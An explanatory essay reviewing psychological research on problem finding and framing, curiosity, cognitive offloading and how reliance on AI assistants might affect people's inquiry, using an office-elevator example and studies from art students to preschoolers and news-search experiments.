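# Does relying on AI answers weaken people's ability to find and frame problems?

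## What it means to find and frame a problem

Problem finding is noticing that something is missing, wrong or unexplained and turning it into a problem worth working on. Psychologists have studied it since the 1960s, mostly as a part of creativity, and the subject had little to do with computers until AI assistants appeared. A person who types a question into ChatGPT or a similar program gets an answer to the question as typed within seconds. People who rely on such answers might notice fewer problems, ask fewer questions of their own, and in time get worse at both. Judging whether they do requires knowing what the skill is and how well it can be measured.

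### The slow elevator

In a standard example, tenants of an office building complain that the elevator is too slow. Most people respond by proposing a stronger motor, better scheduling software, or a new elevator. Wedell-Wedellsborg (2017), in *Are You Solving the Right Problems?*, calls these proposals a solution space because they all assume that the problem is the elevator's speed. Building managers, he writes, suggest putting mirrors next to the elevator instead, because people who can look at themselves lose track of time and complain less. The managers treat the boredom of waiting as the problem, so they leave the elevator's speed unchanged.

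Problem framing is deciding what a problem is about, and so what would count as a solution. Reframing is changing that decision. In the elevator case, a mirror doesn't help if the problem is speed, but it can if the problem is boredom, which a new motor would be an expensive way to reduce. The Irish Times' *Re-framing problems can lead to better range of solutions for your company* gives two more frames: too many people may want the elevator at the same hour, in which case staggered lunch breaks would help, or the tenants may be complaining to get the rent down.

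Whether a frame is good depends on what the people involved care about, which somebody has to find out. If the elevator is making tenants miss appointments, mirrors are a clever answer to the wrong problem, because the tenants will still be late. People often skip that step and stay with the speed frame because it came first. Psychologists call this fixation, which means staying close to the first example or suggestion one has seen even when better options exist. People also choose frames for convenience. Wedell-Wedellsborg and Wichmann (2021) describe people who frame a problem to avoid change, to blame individuals when the system is at fault, or to avoid dealing with a messy reality. Designers have procedures for reframing on purpose, such as Kees Dorst's nine-step method.

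Problem solving is the search for a solution once somebody has stated the problem. In the elevator story, the tenants found the problem, the managers reframed it, and whoever hung the mirrors solved it. These steps are rarely so separate in real cases, because people often learn what a problem is about only by trying to solve it, and then restate it.

The story is also an example of an ill-defined problem, one whose goal, limits or permitted moves are not given in advance. A checkmate-in-two chess puzzle is well-defined because the goal, the board and the rules are given. The elevator complaint leaves open whether the aim is a faster ride or a tenant who stops complaining, how much the owner will spend, and whether office hours can be changed. Framing matters most for ill-defined problems because the person framing them has to decide whatever was not given.

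Wedell-Wedellsborg thinks the skill is scarce in business. He surveyed 106 senior executives from 91 companies in 17 countries, and 85% agreed that their organizations were bad at diagnosing problems. The survey measures what executives believe about their own firms, and the mirror story is a teaching example, so evidence about the skill itself has to come from psychology.

### Thirty-one students and a table of objects

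The founding study began in the early 1960s at the School of the Art Institute of Chicago. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi was a doctoral student at the University of Chicago, and Jacob Getzels, a professor in his department, theorized that creative scientists differ from their peers more in seeing new problems than in solving problems. Getzels distinguished presented problems from discovered ones. With a presented problem, such as finding the area of a square whose side is 4, somebody already knows the question, the method and the answer. With a discovered problem, nobody has yet formulated the question. Most cases lie somewhere between. Discovery is hard to observe as it happens, so Csikszentmihalyi chose to study artists, because an onlooker can watch a drawing take shape from a blank sheet.

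Csikszentmihalyi's *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014) reprints his 1971 paper with Getzels. The researchers took 31 male third- and fourth-year students, one at a time, into a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, including grapes, a velvet hat, a car's gear shift and a prism. Each student picked whatever objects he liked, arranged them on a second table, and drew until he thought the drawing complete, while an observer took notes and photographs. Twenty-three of the 31 said afterwards that this differed little, if at all, from how they usually worked.

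The researchers scored problem finding in two stages. Before a student began to draw, they recorded how many objects he touched, how rarely other students had chosen the same ones, and how closely he explored them. Carrying an object from one table to the other earned 1 point for exploration. Holding it up to the eyes or feeling its weight earned 2, experimenting with it (looking through the lens, folding the hat into new shapes) earned 3, and doing both earned 5. A student's total was one point plus another for each of the three measures on which he scored above the median, so totals ran from 1 to 4.

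They also scored three things during the drawing itself: how far into the session the final structure appeared in the photographs; whether the student changed paper, medium or the objects; and how far the picture departed from the arrangement in front of him.

Five artists and art critics then rated each drawing from 1 to 9 for originality, craftsmanship and overall aesthetic value, without knowing who had made it. Students with higher problem-finding totals before they drew tended to produce drawings that the judges rated as more original. The correlation was 0.54, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means that two scores have no tendency to rise or fall together. For overall value it was 0.40. For craftsmanship it was 0.28, which is too weak to distinguish from chance in a group this size. The weaker link with craftsmanship fits the theory, since looking for a problem should help more with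 what one draws than with how neatly one draws it.

In Csikszentmihalyi's later, simpler summary of the study, the experts preferred drawings that ended up looking nothing like their beginnings to those that were recognizable from the first charcoal strokes. The 1971 figures support this less well than one might expect. The closest measure, the share of the session that passed before the final structure appeared, barely correlated with originality (0.08). Handling many objects (0.52), exploring them closely (0.58) and departing from their arrangement when drawing them (0.61) all correlated with it much more strongly. If the study is right, looking around and being willing to transform what one finds matter, but merely settling late does not seem to help.

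The study is still discussed largely because of what happened to the students. According to Sawyer's *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*, the researchers traced 27 of them five years after graduation and asked about gallery shows, dealers, sales and museums. Those who had worked in a problem-finding way at school were far more successful, and of the 11 students who had done the least problem finding, eight had given up art. That last figure is less decisive than it sounds, because about half of the students overall gave up art, according to HKU's *Problem finding in art*. If two or three more of those 11 men had stayed in art, their group would have given it up at about the same rate as everyone else.

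Csikszentmihalyi's follow-up eighteen years after graduation was more sobering. Some of the most promising former students were teaching, working in real estate or remodeling old houses, and one was a thriving plumbing contractor. The drawing study had included only men, but the women at the school had outscored the men on creativity tests in the wider project and had better ratings from their teachers. None of the women was known professionally as an artist, while at least half a dozen of the men were becoming established. He concluded that personal creativity alone does not explain who produces creative work, and spent much of his later career studying the role of critics, institutions and traditions.

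The correlation of 0.54 is also uncertain. With 31 people, its 95% interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.75, so the true relation could be modest or very strong. The judges agreed poorly about originality, with an agreement coefficient of 0.31, and one judge equated it with honesty and naivety. Pooling the five ratings raises reliability only to 0.69. The researchers also warned against concluding that touching many objects causes originality. A student with an unusual mind may both handle the hat and draw something odd, and making a less imaginative student handle the hat might not make his drawing more original.

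Replications have been mixed. Moore's 1985 study of middle-school students writing stories found a correlation of 0.59. Bouchard and Drauden used a similar method in 1976, and *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Problem Finding* (Abdulla, 2016) reports four correlations from their study, ranging from −0.45 to 0.65. *Problem finding, problem solving, and cognitive controls* (Rostan, 1994) compared 80 men in art and science and found that the critically acclaimed ones spent a larger share of their time finding the problem, though acclaim may also give a person the freedom to do so.

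Not everybody accepted that finding problems was distinct from solving them. Herbert Simon, a psychologist and Nobel laureate in economics, had written a program that reproduced famous discoveries in physics and chemistry within minutes once it had the right data. By Csikszentmihalyi's account, he concluded that creativity is just fast problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon had turned a discovered problem into a presented one. The original scientists had to decide which information mattered for the motion of the planets or the synthesis of urea, whereas Simon had given his program that information along with the method. Simon's position is stronger than this reply suggests, because deciding what information matters could itself be a search of the kind that programs perform. But even if one mechanism underlies both activities, a person can do a great deal of one and very little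 of the other, so it still makes sense to ask whether relying on AI weakens people's ability to find problems.

### Measuring the skill now

Most researchers study problem finding with paper tests, because few have time for a year-long study in an art school. In the most common kind of test, people list problems. *Which Divergent Thinking Index Is More Associated With Problem Finding Ability?* (Abdulla Alabbasi, Reiter-Palmon and colleagues, 2021) describes one such test, given to 90 sixth graders in Bahrain. In one task, the children listed as many problems with friends, peers or schoolmates as they could, whether real or imaginary, present or future. The researchers scored each list for fluency (the number of different problems), flexibility (the number of categories those problems fell into) and originality (the number of problems that hardly any other child had thought of).

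Such tests are cheap, and raters agree well on the scores. Their obvious weakness is that a child who reads the instruction already knows there are problems to look for, while outside the classroom people mostly have to notice the problems that matter without being prompted. The art students had no such prompt, which is one reason the study of them still gets so much attention.

Other tests give people a situation or some data and ask for questions or hypotheses. Researchers can count these or have judges rate them, and the two measures can give different results. In a study of 60 people by Ambrosio, which Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues review, scores on a general test of creative thinking correlated at 0.41 with the number of problems people found and at −0.08 with the quality of those problems. Artley and colleagues also got different results for number and quality. So a finding that a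 group "asked more questions" doesn't show whether the questions were good.

The natural way to measure framing is to ask each person to write a problem statement and have experts rate it for novelty and usefulness without knowing who wrote it. Both ratings are necessary because a frame can be novel without being useful, such as attributing the elevator complaint to tenants' horoscopes, or perhaps useful without being novel, such as attributing it to a slow elevator. Expert ratings best capture what people mean by a good frame, but they are expensive and noisy, as the five art judges showed. An experiment that relies on them needs several judges and many participants for a null result to be informative.

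### How closely it goes with creativity

The best summary of this literature is a meta-analysis that Abdulla carried out for his dissertation and published for a wider audience with Paek and colleagues in *Problem Finding and Creativity* (2018). It pooled the results of 40 studies from 1960 to 2015, with 6,649 participants from young children to adults, and found an average correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity (95% interval 0.11 to 0.32).

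A correlation of 0.22 is real but modest. Differences in problem finding account for about 5% of the differences in creativity scores (0.22 squared is about 0.05). Among 100 people from the better half at problem finding, one would expect 57 to be in the more creative half as well, assuming bell-shaped scores, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. This is quite respectable for psychology. Other meta-analyses that Abdulla cites give 0.22 for creative achievement and divergent thinking (producing many different responses to an open prompt) and 0.17 for creativity and IQ. But it is far below the 0.54 found at the art school, and below what one would expect if creative work consisted mostly of finding the problem.

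The individual results behind the average also varied widely, from −0.50 to 0.99, and Abdulla estimated that nearly 99% of this variation was beyond what chance would produce. The 0.99 is suspect because two separate psychological tests almost never agree that closely. It comes from a 1978 study by Frederiksen and Ward with 2,636 participants, which also supplied a correlation of 0.06. Leaving out the 0.99 lowers the average only slightly, to 0.20. The analysis pooled 196 correlations from the 40 studies, including 40 from a single 1996 study. Correlations from the same people are not independent evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval from 0.11 to 0.32.

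Some of the disagreement reflects differences in subject matter. Problem finding had a correlation with creativity of 0.36 in writing, 0.20 in art, and 0.16 in science and mathematics. For social matters and the humanities, the estimate was 0.09, with an interval wide enough to include zero. Whether a study used the term problem finding, problem posing or problem construction made no detectable difference. The correlation was, if anything, slightly higher (0.25) where researchers judged creative products, so it cannot be due entirely to the similarity between tests that ask for many problems and creativity tests that ask for many ideas.

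Studies conflict on which parts of divergent thinking are linked to problem finding. A typical test of divergent thinking asks for uses of a spoon, and researchers score the answers for fluency, flexibility and originality, as they do lists of problems. In the meta-analysis, flexibility had the weakest link with problem finding, at 0.15, compared with 0.29 for originality and 0.31 for fluency, although the interval for fluency extended below zero. Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues instead found the strongest link for flexibility among their 90 sixth graders. When the children listed uses for a spoon, a wheel and a toothbrush, the flexibility of their answers had correlations of 0.71 to 0.76 with their problem-finding scores, and the correlations for fluency and originality were somewhat lower. In a statistical model that included all three, flexibility predicted the number of problems a child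 listed, with a coefficient of 0.78, and fluency added almost nothing.

This result is fragile, though it is appealing because moving between categories of idea sounds a lot like moving between frames. The children's fluency and flexibility correlated at 0.88, which makes it hard to separate their effects statistically. When the same children listed what an abstract figure might represent, the correlations with problem finding fell to between 0.14 and 0.31, so a good part of the strong result may reflect ease with words. The safest reading is that good problem finders tend to produce varied and unusual ideas, and that nobody has yet shown which matters more.

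### Can people get better at it, or worse?

Leaving questions to an AI can weaken problem finding through disuse only if practice strengthens it. But the evidence on whether training improves problem finding is thin, and most of it is about something related rather than problem finding itself.

On the effect of training, researchers usually cite a 2004 meta-analysis of creativity training by Scott, Leritz and Mumford. According to Abdulla Alabbasi and colleagues, it suggests that training in problem finding is the most effective kind for improving creativity. This is encouraging, but the outcome is creativity, so one has to infer that problem finding improved too. *An Experimental Comparison of Approaches*, by MacGregor, Cunningham and Walinga, reports two experiments that compared training in restructuring, which means learning to see the elements of a puzzle in a new relation, with training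 in fluency, flexibility and originality. The experiments focused on insight problems, which people solve by dropping a false assumption. That is close to reframing, but people are given the puzzle and told that it has a solution, so even a large gain would not show whether trained people notice more problems when nobody asks them to.

The meta-analysis of 40 studies can't show whether teaching improves problem finding, because Abdulla deliberately excluded the effects of interventions and used only measurements taken before them. Sawyer, who has studied how art and design professors teach, reports that the best of them teach students to work in a problem-finding way. His observation is informed, but he admires the theory and had no comparison group. Test scores can also mislead. Changing the instructions alone can considerably shift results on divergent-thinking tests, so a class that scores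 higher after a course may just have learned what the examiners look for.

People can probably learn to look for problems more often and to try more than one frame. It is much less certain how far this carries over from the classroom to the rest of life. Even if training clearly works, that would not show that people get worse when they stop practicing. Some skills fade without practice, such as speaking a foreign language, while others last, such as riding a bicycle. None of this research tracked people who stopped practicing, so it can't show which kind of skill problem finding is.

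An experienced designer who hands questions to an AI may weaken a skill she already has, but a twelve-year-old who does the same may never build it. Much therefore depends on the kind of help children and novices get. Educators use the word scaffolding for help, such as hints or questions, that supports a learner's own work and that the teacher withdraws as the learner's skill grows. A finished answer is different because it contains no support that the teacher could gradually withdraw.

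### Three claims and the experiment each one needs

Cognitive offloading is using an external aid, such as a note, a search engine or an AI, to reduce the mental work a task demands. People have always done this, partly to save effort, and familiar forms such as shopping lists cause little concern. A newer possibility is offloading the choice of question as well as the search for an answer. Critics who worry about this tend to treat three separate claims as one, though each could be true or false independently of the others.

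Suppose the owner of the office building asks an assistant how to make the elevator faster, gets eight sensible proposals, and picks one. She never wonders what exactly bothers the tenants, though without the assistant she might have gone downstairs and asked them. This is displacement, which means doing less of the asking or framing oneself while an AI is available, whether or not the ability has changed. To test for it, researchers would randomly assign people to work on the same ill-defined problem with or without an AI, record everything they do, and compare how many questions they raise and how many frames they consider on their own. They would have to separate each person's contributions from the assistant's, which is easy in a chat log but harder for thoughts that nobody types. Displacement may not hurt the owner, since the assistant may ask better questions than she would have. Whether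 it matters even then is a question about what philosophers call epistemic agency, a person's control over what they inquire into, how they inquire, and what they come to believe.

The claim that people frame problems worse with an AI's help is about assisted performance, meaning how well a person does a task with that help. Here the assistant might suggest mirrors to the owner straight away, giving her a better frame than she would have found alone. Or it might suggest eight variations on a faster motor and keep her thinking of the problem as one of speed. The experiment again assigns people at random to work with or without an AI, but now experts rate each person's final frames without knowing which group the person was in. It would help to also rate frames that the AI wrote alone. If those score as high as the joint work, the people contributed little to it.

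Loss of ability is the most serious of the three claims and the hardest to establish. It means doing worse without the AI than one would have done had one never used it. A student who improves over a school year may still have lost something, if she would have improved more by working alone. Nobody can directly observe how she would have done, but researchers can randomly assign people to practice with or without an AI and then give both groups the same unaided test, meaning one taken without the AI. The test has to require people to come up with new problems and new frames, because a test of remembered answers would measure recall instead.

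Comparing AI users only with their own earlier scores is not enough to show that AI caused a change, because people also tire, get bored or learn from the first test. Comparing heavy and light users outside an experiment is not enough either, because people who dislike framing problems may be the ones who use AI most. Someone who does badly ten minutes after losing the assistant may be annoyed or still have its suggestions in mind, and could be back to normal by the next morning. A second unaided test some weeks later would help distinguish a temporary decline from a lasting one. Half an hour with a chatbot in a laboratory is also weak evidence about the effects of using one for five years.

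## Why an answer can end an inquiry

The building owner who picked one of the assistant's eight proposals for a faster elevator never asked her tenants what bothered them. Her inquiry could have gone further at several points. A person senses a gap in what she knows, decides whether to pursue it, chooses how to close it, and then either stops or asks something else. An easily obtained, finished answer could affect each step. Psychologists have studied some of the steps much more closely than others, and mostly with trivia questions, search engines and toys rather than AI assistants.

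### Sensing a gap

Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a kind of deprivation that comes from perceiving a gap in one's knowledge or understanding. He wanted to explain why curiosity is intense but passes quickly, why it accompanies impulsive behavior, and why satisfying it is often disappointing. *The demand for and avoidance of information* notes that the deprivation can be strong enough for people to make real sacrifices for information they have no practical use for.

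People aren't curious about a gap in their knowledge that they haven't noticed, however large it is. The owner wonders which motor to buy because she knows that she doesn't know, but she doesn't wonder what the tenants dislike about waiting because it hasn't occurred to her that she doesn't know that either.

On this account, an answer ends curiosity by removing the feeling of deprivation. Even a poor answer has this effect if it seems complete, because people are bothered by the gap they perceive.

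But answers also open gaps, because people need to know something about a subject to see what they are missing. An owner who learns that most complaints come on Monday mornings will probably wonder what is different about Mondays. *A framework for single and multi-agent human-AI curiosity ecosystems* (Monosov, 2026) describes a simple model of this by the psychologist Kou Murayama. Items of knowledge form a network, each linked to a fixed fraction of the others, and a learner acquires them in random order. The number of open gaps rises until the learner knows half the items, and then falls. If a gap is any linked pair of which the learner knows only one item, and there are ten items that are all linked, someone who knows one item has 9 gaps, someone who knows five has 25, and someone who knows nine has 9 again. Real subjects have no fixed list of items, so even experts may never get past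 the halfway point.

*More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026) reviews a common finding that people are most curious about a question when they are moderately confident that they already know the answer. This fits the idea that some knowledge feeds curiosity. People's motives also matter. Noordewier and van Dijk (2020) distinguish wanting to end the uncertainty of not knowing from wanting to discover something new. A complete answer gives people who want to end uncertainty a reason to stop, while those who want to discover something new may continue exploring.

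### Deciding whether to pursue it

Nobody pursues every gap she notices. Monosov, a neuroscientist at Johns Hopkins University, treats asking a question as a choice among competing values, which he adds up in a weighted sum. In simplified notation, the value of a question to a person is

V = ψI − λC + τL − φO

Here, I is the immediate value of reducing uncertainty, and C is the effort, time and attention required. L is the delayed benefit of answering the further questions that this one raises. O is the value of leaving the question open. For instance, a scientist may keep a hypothesis open so that she can run a more informative experiment, and a patient may prefer not to learn a genetic result. The Greek letters are weights for how much the person cares about each term. All four terms are what she expects before asking, and the higher V is, the more likely she is to pursue the question.

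Suppose the owner is choosing between asking which motor would make the elevator faster and asking what bothers the tenants about the wait. The numbers below are invented, and all four weights are 1.

| Question | I | C | L | O | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which motor? (no assistant) | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| What bothers the tenants? (no assistant) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Which motor? (with assistant) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
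| What bothers the tenants? (with assistant) | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The tenant question has a high L because the answer would lead to other useful questions, and an O of 1 because part of her would rather not hear the complaints. Without an assistant, she talks to the tenants, because the tenant question scores 4 and the motor question scores 2. The assistant saves her the calls to elevator companies, which reduces the effort for the motor question from 5 to 1 and raises its score to 6, so she pursues that question instead. The motor question has displaced the tenant question, though her ability and her curiosity about each question (I), meaning how much she wants the answer for its own sake, haven't changed.

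The outcome depends on which questions the assistant makes easier to pursue. If it also drafted a short survey for the tenants, the effort of asking them might fall from 4 to 1. The value of that question would then rise to 7, and she would choose it again. She might also pursue both questions, which Monosov's framework allows. An easier question displaces a harder one only if time or attention is short, or if the answer to the easier one makes the matter look settled.

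The example depends on curiosity staying the same when an answer becomes easier or harder to get. This needs testing, because people value other rewards less when they have to wait or work for them. Liquin tested it in three experiments with 419 people in total. In one, 82 students rated their curiosity about 40 trivia questions, such as which planet is the hottest, on a scale from 1 to 7. Before each rating, they learned whether they would have to press a key 15 or 60 times to see the answer. Pressing it 15 times took 3.4 seconds on average, and 60 times took 11.5. Mean curiosity was 3.53 for the low-effort questions and 3.56 for the high-effort ones. The data were about 133 times more likely under a model with no effect of effort than under a model with one.

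The other two experiments let about half the participants skip the effort and go without the answer. In an online sample of American adults, those with this choice saw the answer for 4.9 of 10 easy questions and 4.1 of 10 laborious ones, though their curiosity ratings were nearly identical (3.49 and 3.43). Students who had to solve a word puzzle to see each answer attempted 9.1 of 10 easy puzzles and 8.0 of 10 hard ones, again with no detectable difference in curiosity. People were still much more likely to seek an answer when they were more curious. In the online sample, they sought it 5% of the time when they rated their curiosity 1 and 83% of the time when they rated it 7.

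However, online participants who could not skip were slightly more curious about low-effort answers (4.36 versus 4.20), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The difference appeared only among people who were already very sure of the answer, and it did not recur in the puzzle experiment.

These results support Monosov's separation of curiosity from the effort needed to get an answer. They also weaken the simplest version of the worry about AI, because people looked up more answers when doing so took less effort. But the experiments could not show whether easy questions displace better ones, since nobody had to give up a hard question to get an easy answer. The differences in effort were also tiny compared with the difference between asking an assistant and spending an afternoon with tenants. Finally, the keypresses had nothing to do with the subject, whereas effort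 in real inquiry is often part of the learning. Someone who reads a book to settle one question may come across others.

### Choosing how to close it

Once the owner wants to know something, she can think it through, ask a colleague, search the web or ask an AI assistant. In an influential review of cognitive offloading, Risko and Gilbert (2016) argued that people make this choice partly by judging how well they would do with and without the aid. These judgments about one's own thinking, known as metacognition, can be wrong. A person who underestimates herself will offload work she could have done well.

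Gilbert and colleagues later tested this with memory. Participants could earn the full reward for each item they remembered unaided, or a smaller reward per item while using reminders. They chose reminders more often than they should have to maximize their earnings. This bias was strongest in people who underestimated their own memory, and it disappeared when the researchers advised participants which strategy would probably earn more. If the same holds for asking questions, some people may turn to an assistant because they wrongly think they are bad at framing problems. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in these experiments had to frame a problem.

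Offloading may also make people more likely to offload again. In a 2017 experiment by Storm, Stone and Benjamin, people who had used Google for hard trivia questions were more likely than others to use it for easier ones afterwards. But Storm's group has also found that saving old information on a computer can make it easier to learn something new.

*Google effects on memory* (Sparrow, Liu and Wegner, 2011) makes a more dramatic claim, that people now automatically think of the internet whenever they don't know something. In one of its four studies, participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, then named the color of words on a screen while holding a six-digit number in memory. People tend to name a word's color more slowly when its meaning is already on their minds. After hard questions, participants were especially slow on words such as "Google", which the researchers took as a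 sign that not knowing had made them think of computers.

This result did not replicate when Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in a large replication project published in 2018. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed, with p-values of 0.26 in the initial round and 0.45 after a second round brought the total to 234 people. By the usual standard, a p-value must be below 0.05 to count as evidence of an effect. Sparrow objected that the replicators had shown each word more than once, had asked people to memorize a number only once per block of words, and had used outdated computer terms.

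*No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (Hesselmann, 2020) addressed all three objections in a study of 117 people in Germany. Hesselmann used a new number for every word, showed no word twice, and replaced terms like "Netscape" with ones like "WLAN". Among the 89 people in his main analysis, the average response after hard questions took 821 milliseconds for internet words and 825 for other words. After easy questions, where the theory predicts a smaller difference, the averages were 901 for internet words and 830 for other words. The data were about five times more likely if the predicted effect did not exist than if it did. Contrary to his registered plan, Hesselmann dropped older participants after collecting the data, but including them strengthened the evidence against the effect.

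The failed replications concern only the color-naming experiment. Sparrow and colleagues also found that people who expected to have access to information later remembered less of it, but were better at remembering where to find it. That finding is better supported. *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information* (Schooler and Storm, 2021) found the same kind of effect when people regarded the saving process as reliable. Remembering less could make people worse at finding problems in the long run, because they notice gaps by drawing on what they already know. Someone who remembers little about elevators or tenants will see less that needs explaining. But forgetting a saved fact doesn't mean a person has stopped asking questions, and neither study measured whether people asked fewer.

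### Stopping or asking something further

People who look something up can mistake the information they found for their own knowledge. In nine experiments published in 2015, Fisher, Goddu and Keil found that searching online inflated people's sense of how much they knew. In the basic design, some participants looked up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, while others did not use the internet. Both groups then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects on their own, and those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings. They had learned nothing about those subjects, so new knowledge can't explain their higher ratings.

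Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect across four experiments and compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching. The searchers rated their explanatory ability higher, which suggests that the effect isn't only due to good explanations making people feel clever.

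If people become curious only when they notice a gap in their knowledge, then inflated confidence should end some inquiries early. This is plausible, but the ratings alone don't establish it, because people who feel knowledgeable may still ask more questions. It is also hard to guess how an AI assistant would change the effect. Users do less of the searching, so the answer might feel less like their own work, but the explanation is fitted to their wording, which might make it feel more like their own thought.

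The best evidence that an answer can stop people from exploring comes from preschoolers. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) built a toy out of colored pipes with four hidden functions. It squeaked, lit up, played notes, and showed children their own faces in mirrors inside a pair of tubes. They gave it to 85 children aged four to six at a science museum. For some children, an adult said she would show them how the toy worked, then made it squeak. For others, she either gave the same demonstration but broke off right afterwards to attend to something else, made the toy squeak as if by accident, or showed them nothing. All the children then played with the toy for as long as they liked.

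| What the adult did | Kinds of action tried | Other functions found (of 3) | Seconds of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 4.00 | 0.72 | 119 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 5.30 | 1.30 | 180 |
| Found it "by accident" | 5.90 | 1.20 | 133 |
| Showed nothing | 6.15 | 1.15 | 206 |

Bonawitz and colleagues explain this as sensible reasoning rather than passivity. A helpful teacher who knows the toy would show everything interesting it does, so if she shows only the squeak, there is probably nothing else to find. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a child initially thinks the toy is equally likely to do one thing or two, and expects a teacher who knew of a second function to leave it out one time in ten. After seeing only the squeak, the child should put the chance of a second function at 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9%. If the adult found the squeak by accident, her not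 showing anything else isn't evidence against a second function, and the chance stays at 50%.

A second experiment, with 64 children, supported this explanation. Children who overheard the adult teaching another child explored about as narrowly as those she taught directly, finding an average of 0.75 other functions compared with 0.50. Those who overheard her teaching a parent found an average of 1.31. The researchers suggest that children expect a teacher to leave out different things for an adult than for a child. They concede that the children may simply have paid less attention to their own parents.

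But teaching doesn't always narrow exploration. Zsoldos and Király (2025), in *Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration*, gave a similar toy to 148 Hungarian preschoolers. Some watched an adult demonstrate a function and heard her say that this was how one could play with the toy. Others found a function themselves before she said the same thing. The children who saw the demonstration then tried 4.4 kinds of action on average, compared with 5.8 for those who had found a function themselves and about 6 for children who got no such instruction. The children's discoveries of other functions showed a similar pattern, but the main comparison was not significant after the researchers corrected for running two tests.

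This suggests that it matters whether children have done some exploring before they hear the answer, but the evidence is not conclusive. Zsoldos and Király had to replace ten children in the two discovery groups who were unwilling or unable to find a function, so those who remained may have been keener explorers than average. In another of their analyses, children who received instruction tried fewer kinds of action overall, whether or not they had found the function first.

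### After many cheap answers

So far, only the effort a question takes has changed, while the owner's weights have stayed the same. Monosov suggests that the weights may change too. In his framework, a running average of how fast, effortful and fruitful a person's recent questions were gradually shifts how much she cares about each term. Frequent quick answers work like small rewards and may make her want more of them.

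Suppose that months of this reduce the owner's weight on delayed return (τ) from 1 to 0.4, and she then loses access to her assistant. At the original costs, the motor question is worth 6 − 5 + 0.4 = 1.4, and the tenant question is worth 4 − 4 + 2 − 1 = 1. She now picks the motor question even without an AI. Researchers who tested her without AI would see her neglect the tenants and might conclude that she had lost the ability to frame the problem. But she might interview them well if someone suggested it. A change in what people want to ask can look the same on a test as a loss of ability, unless the test also explicitly prompts them to look for other problems.

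Monosov doesn't predict that drift always favors the cheap question. Leaving O aside, as he does, it strengthens the pull of the cheap question when

ΔI·Δψ + ΔL·Δτ > ΔC·Δλ

where ΔI, ΔL and ΔC are the cheap question's values minus the harder question's, and Δψ, Δτ and Δλ are the changes in the weights. With the assistant, the owner's differences are 2, −4 and −3. Suppose her weight on immediate answers rises by 0.1 and her weight on delayed return falls by 0.1. The left side is then 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If easy answers have also made her less tolerant of effort, λ rises, the right side is negative, and the cheap question gains. But if easy answers leave her with energy to spare, she may mind effort less. Once λ falls by more than 0.2, the right side exceeds 0.6 and the tenant question gains instead.

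Either result is therefore mathematically possible, and only data can show which is typical. Drift toward impatience is one possible explanation for why researchers have seen people persist less after AI help.

### From trivia and toys to AI

The claim most likely to apply to AI is that people pursue answers that are easy to get more readily than harder-to-get ones they are equally curious about. Assistants are unlikely to be an exception, and the effect could be much larger when they save someone an afternoon rather than eight seconds. People who use AI probably misjudge their own ability too, since that mistake is about themselves and not about a particular tool.

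It is much less clear that an assistant's answer makes adults stop inquiring. A user who sees eight well-organized proposals may infer, as the preschoolers did, that a knowledgeable helper would have mentioned anything else that mattered. That inference would often be wrong, because an assistant that answers the question as typed may omit whatever the user left out of it. She may also fixate on the proposals simply because she saw them first. But asking a follow-up question in a chat takes almost no effort, so some people may ask more of them than they would have asked a librarian.

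Evidence is scarcest for noticing a gap in the first place, the step that matters most to problem finding. In Liquin's, Sparrow's and Hesselmann's studies, the experimenter supplied the questions. The preschoolers were freer, but they were given a toy and invited to play with it. Drift is conjecture too, as Monosov acknowledges. He proposes testing it by changing what people have recently been asking about and recording which questions they choose over the following days.

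## What people ask an AI and how widely they search

People might ask an AI assistant more questions than they would ask a person, partly because they worry less about looking foolish. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Asking generative artificial intelligence the right questions improves writing performance*. During a writing task, learners who could question a generative AI asked significantly more questions than learners who could question a human tutor online.

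Learners with the AI tended to ask one-off, direct questions about what something meant or how to do it, while learners with the tutor had longer exchanges and tended to request feedback indirectly. For instance, a learner with the AI might ask how to structure a conclusion, while a learner with the tutor might say she isn't sure her ending works. Direct questions were associated with better writing, and statistically they accounted for at least part of the difference in performance between the groups.

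Cheng and colleagues suggest that learners may be less hesitant to admit ignorance to an AI. If so, an assistant helps people ask about gaps in their knowledge that they would rather hide, but it may help less with gaps they haven't noticed. Someone who asks how to structure a conclusion has already decided what the problem is, whereas telling a tutor that the ending isn't working lets the tutor reply that the trouble starts in the second paragraph. The experiment measured learners' performance while they wrote with the AI at hand, and it compared the AI with a tutor rather than with working alone.

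A much larger experiment also found that people asked more. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, analyzed 37,561 readers who used the search box on the Washington Post's website in October and early November 2024. The newspaper randomly chose some readers to see an AI answer, citing up to five articles, above the usual list of results. The rest saw only the list. Readers with AI answers searched 29% more often. After a search, they were 11 percentage points more likely to search again without opening an article. About 21% of searches ended the visit in both groups. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that people stop searching once they have an answer. But some of the extra searches may have been second attempts at questions the AI had answered badly, which the counts don't distinguish from new questions.

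*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* had the opposite result. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.) In the spring of 2023, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people in the United States which SUV in each of five pairs had more cargo space for its length. Those using an AI search tool built on GPT-3.5 made an average of 1.9 queries per task, compared with 2.5 for those using an ordinary search engine, and finished in about half the time.

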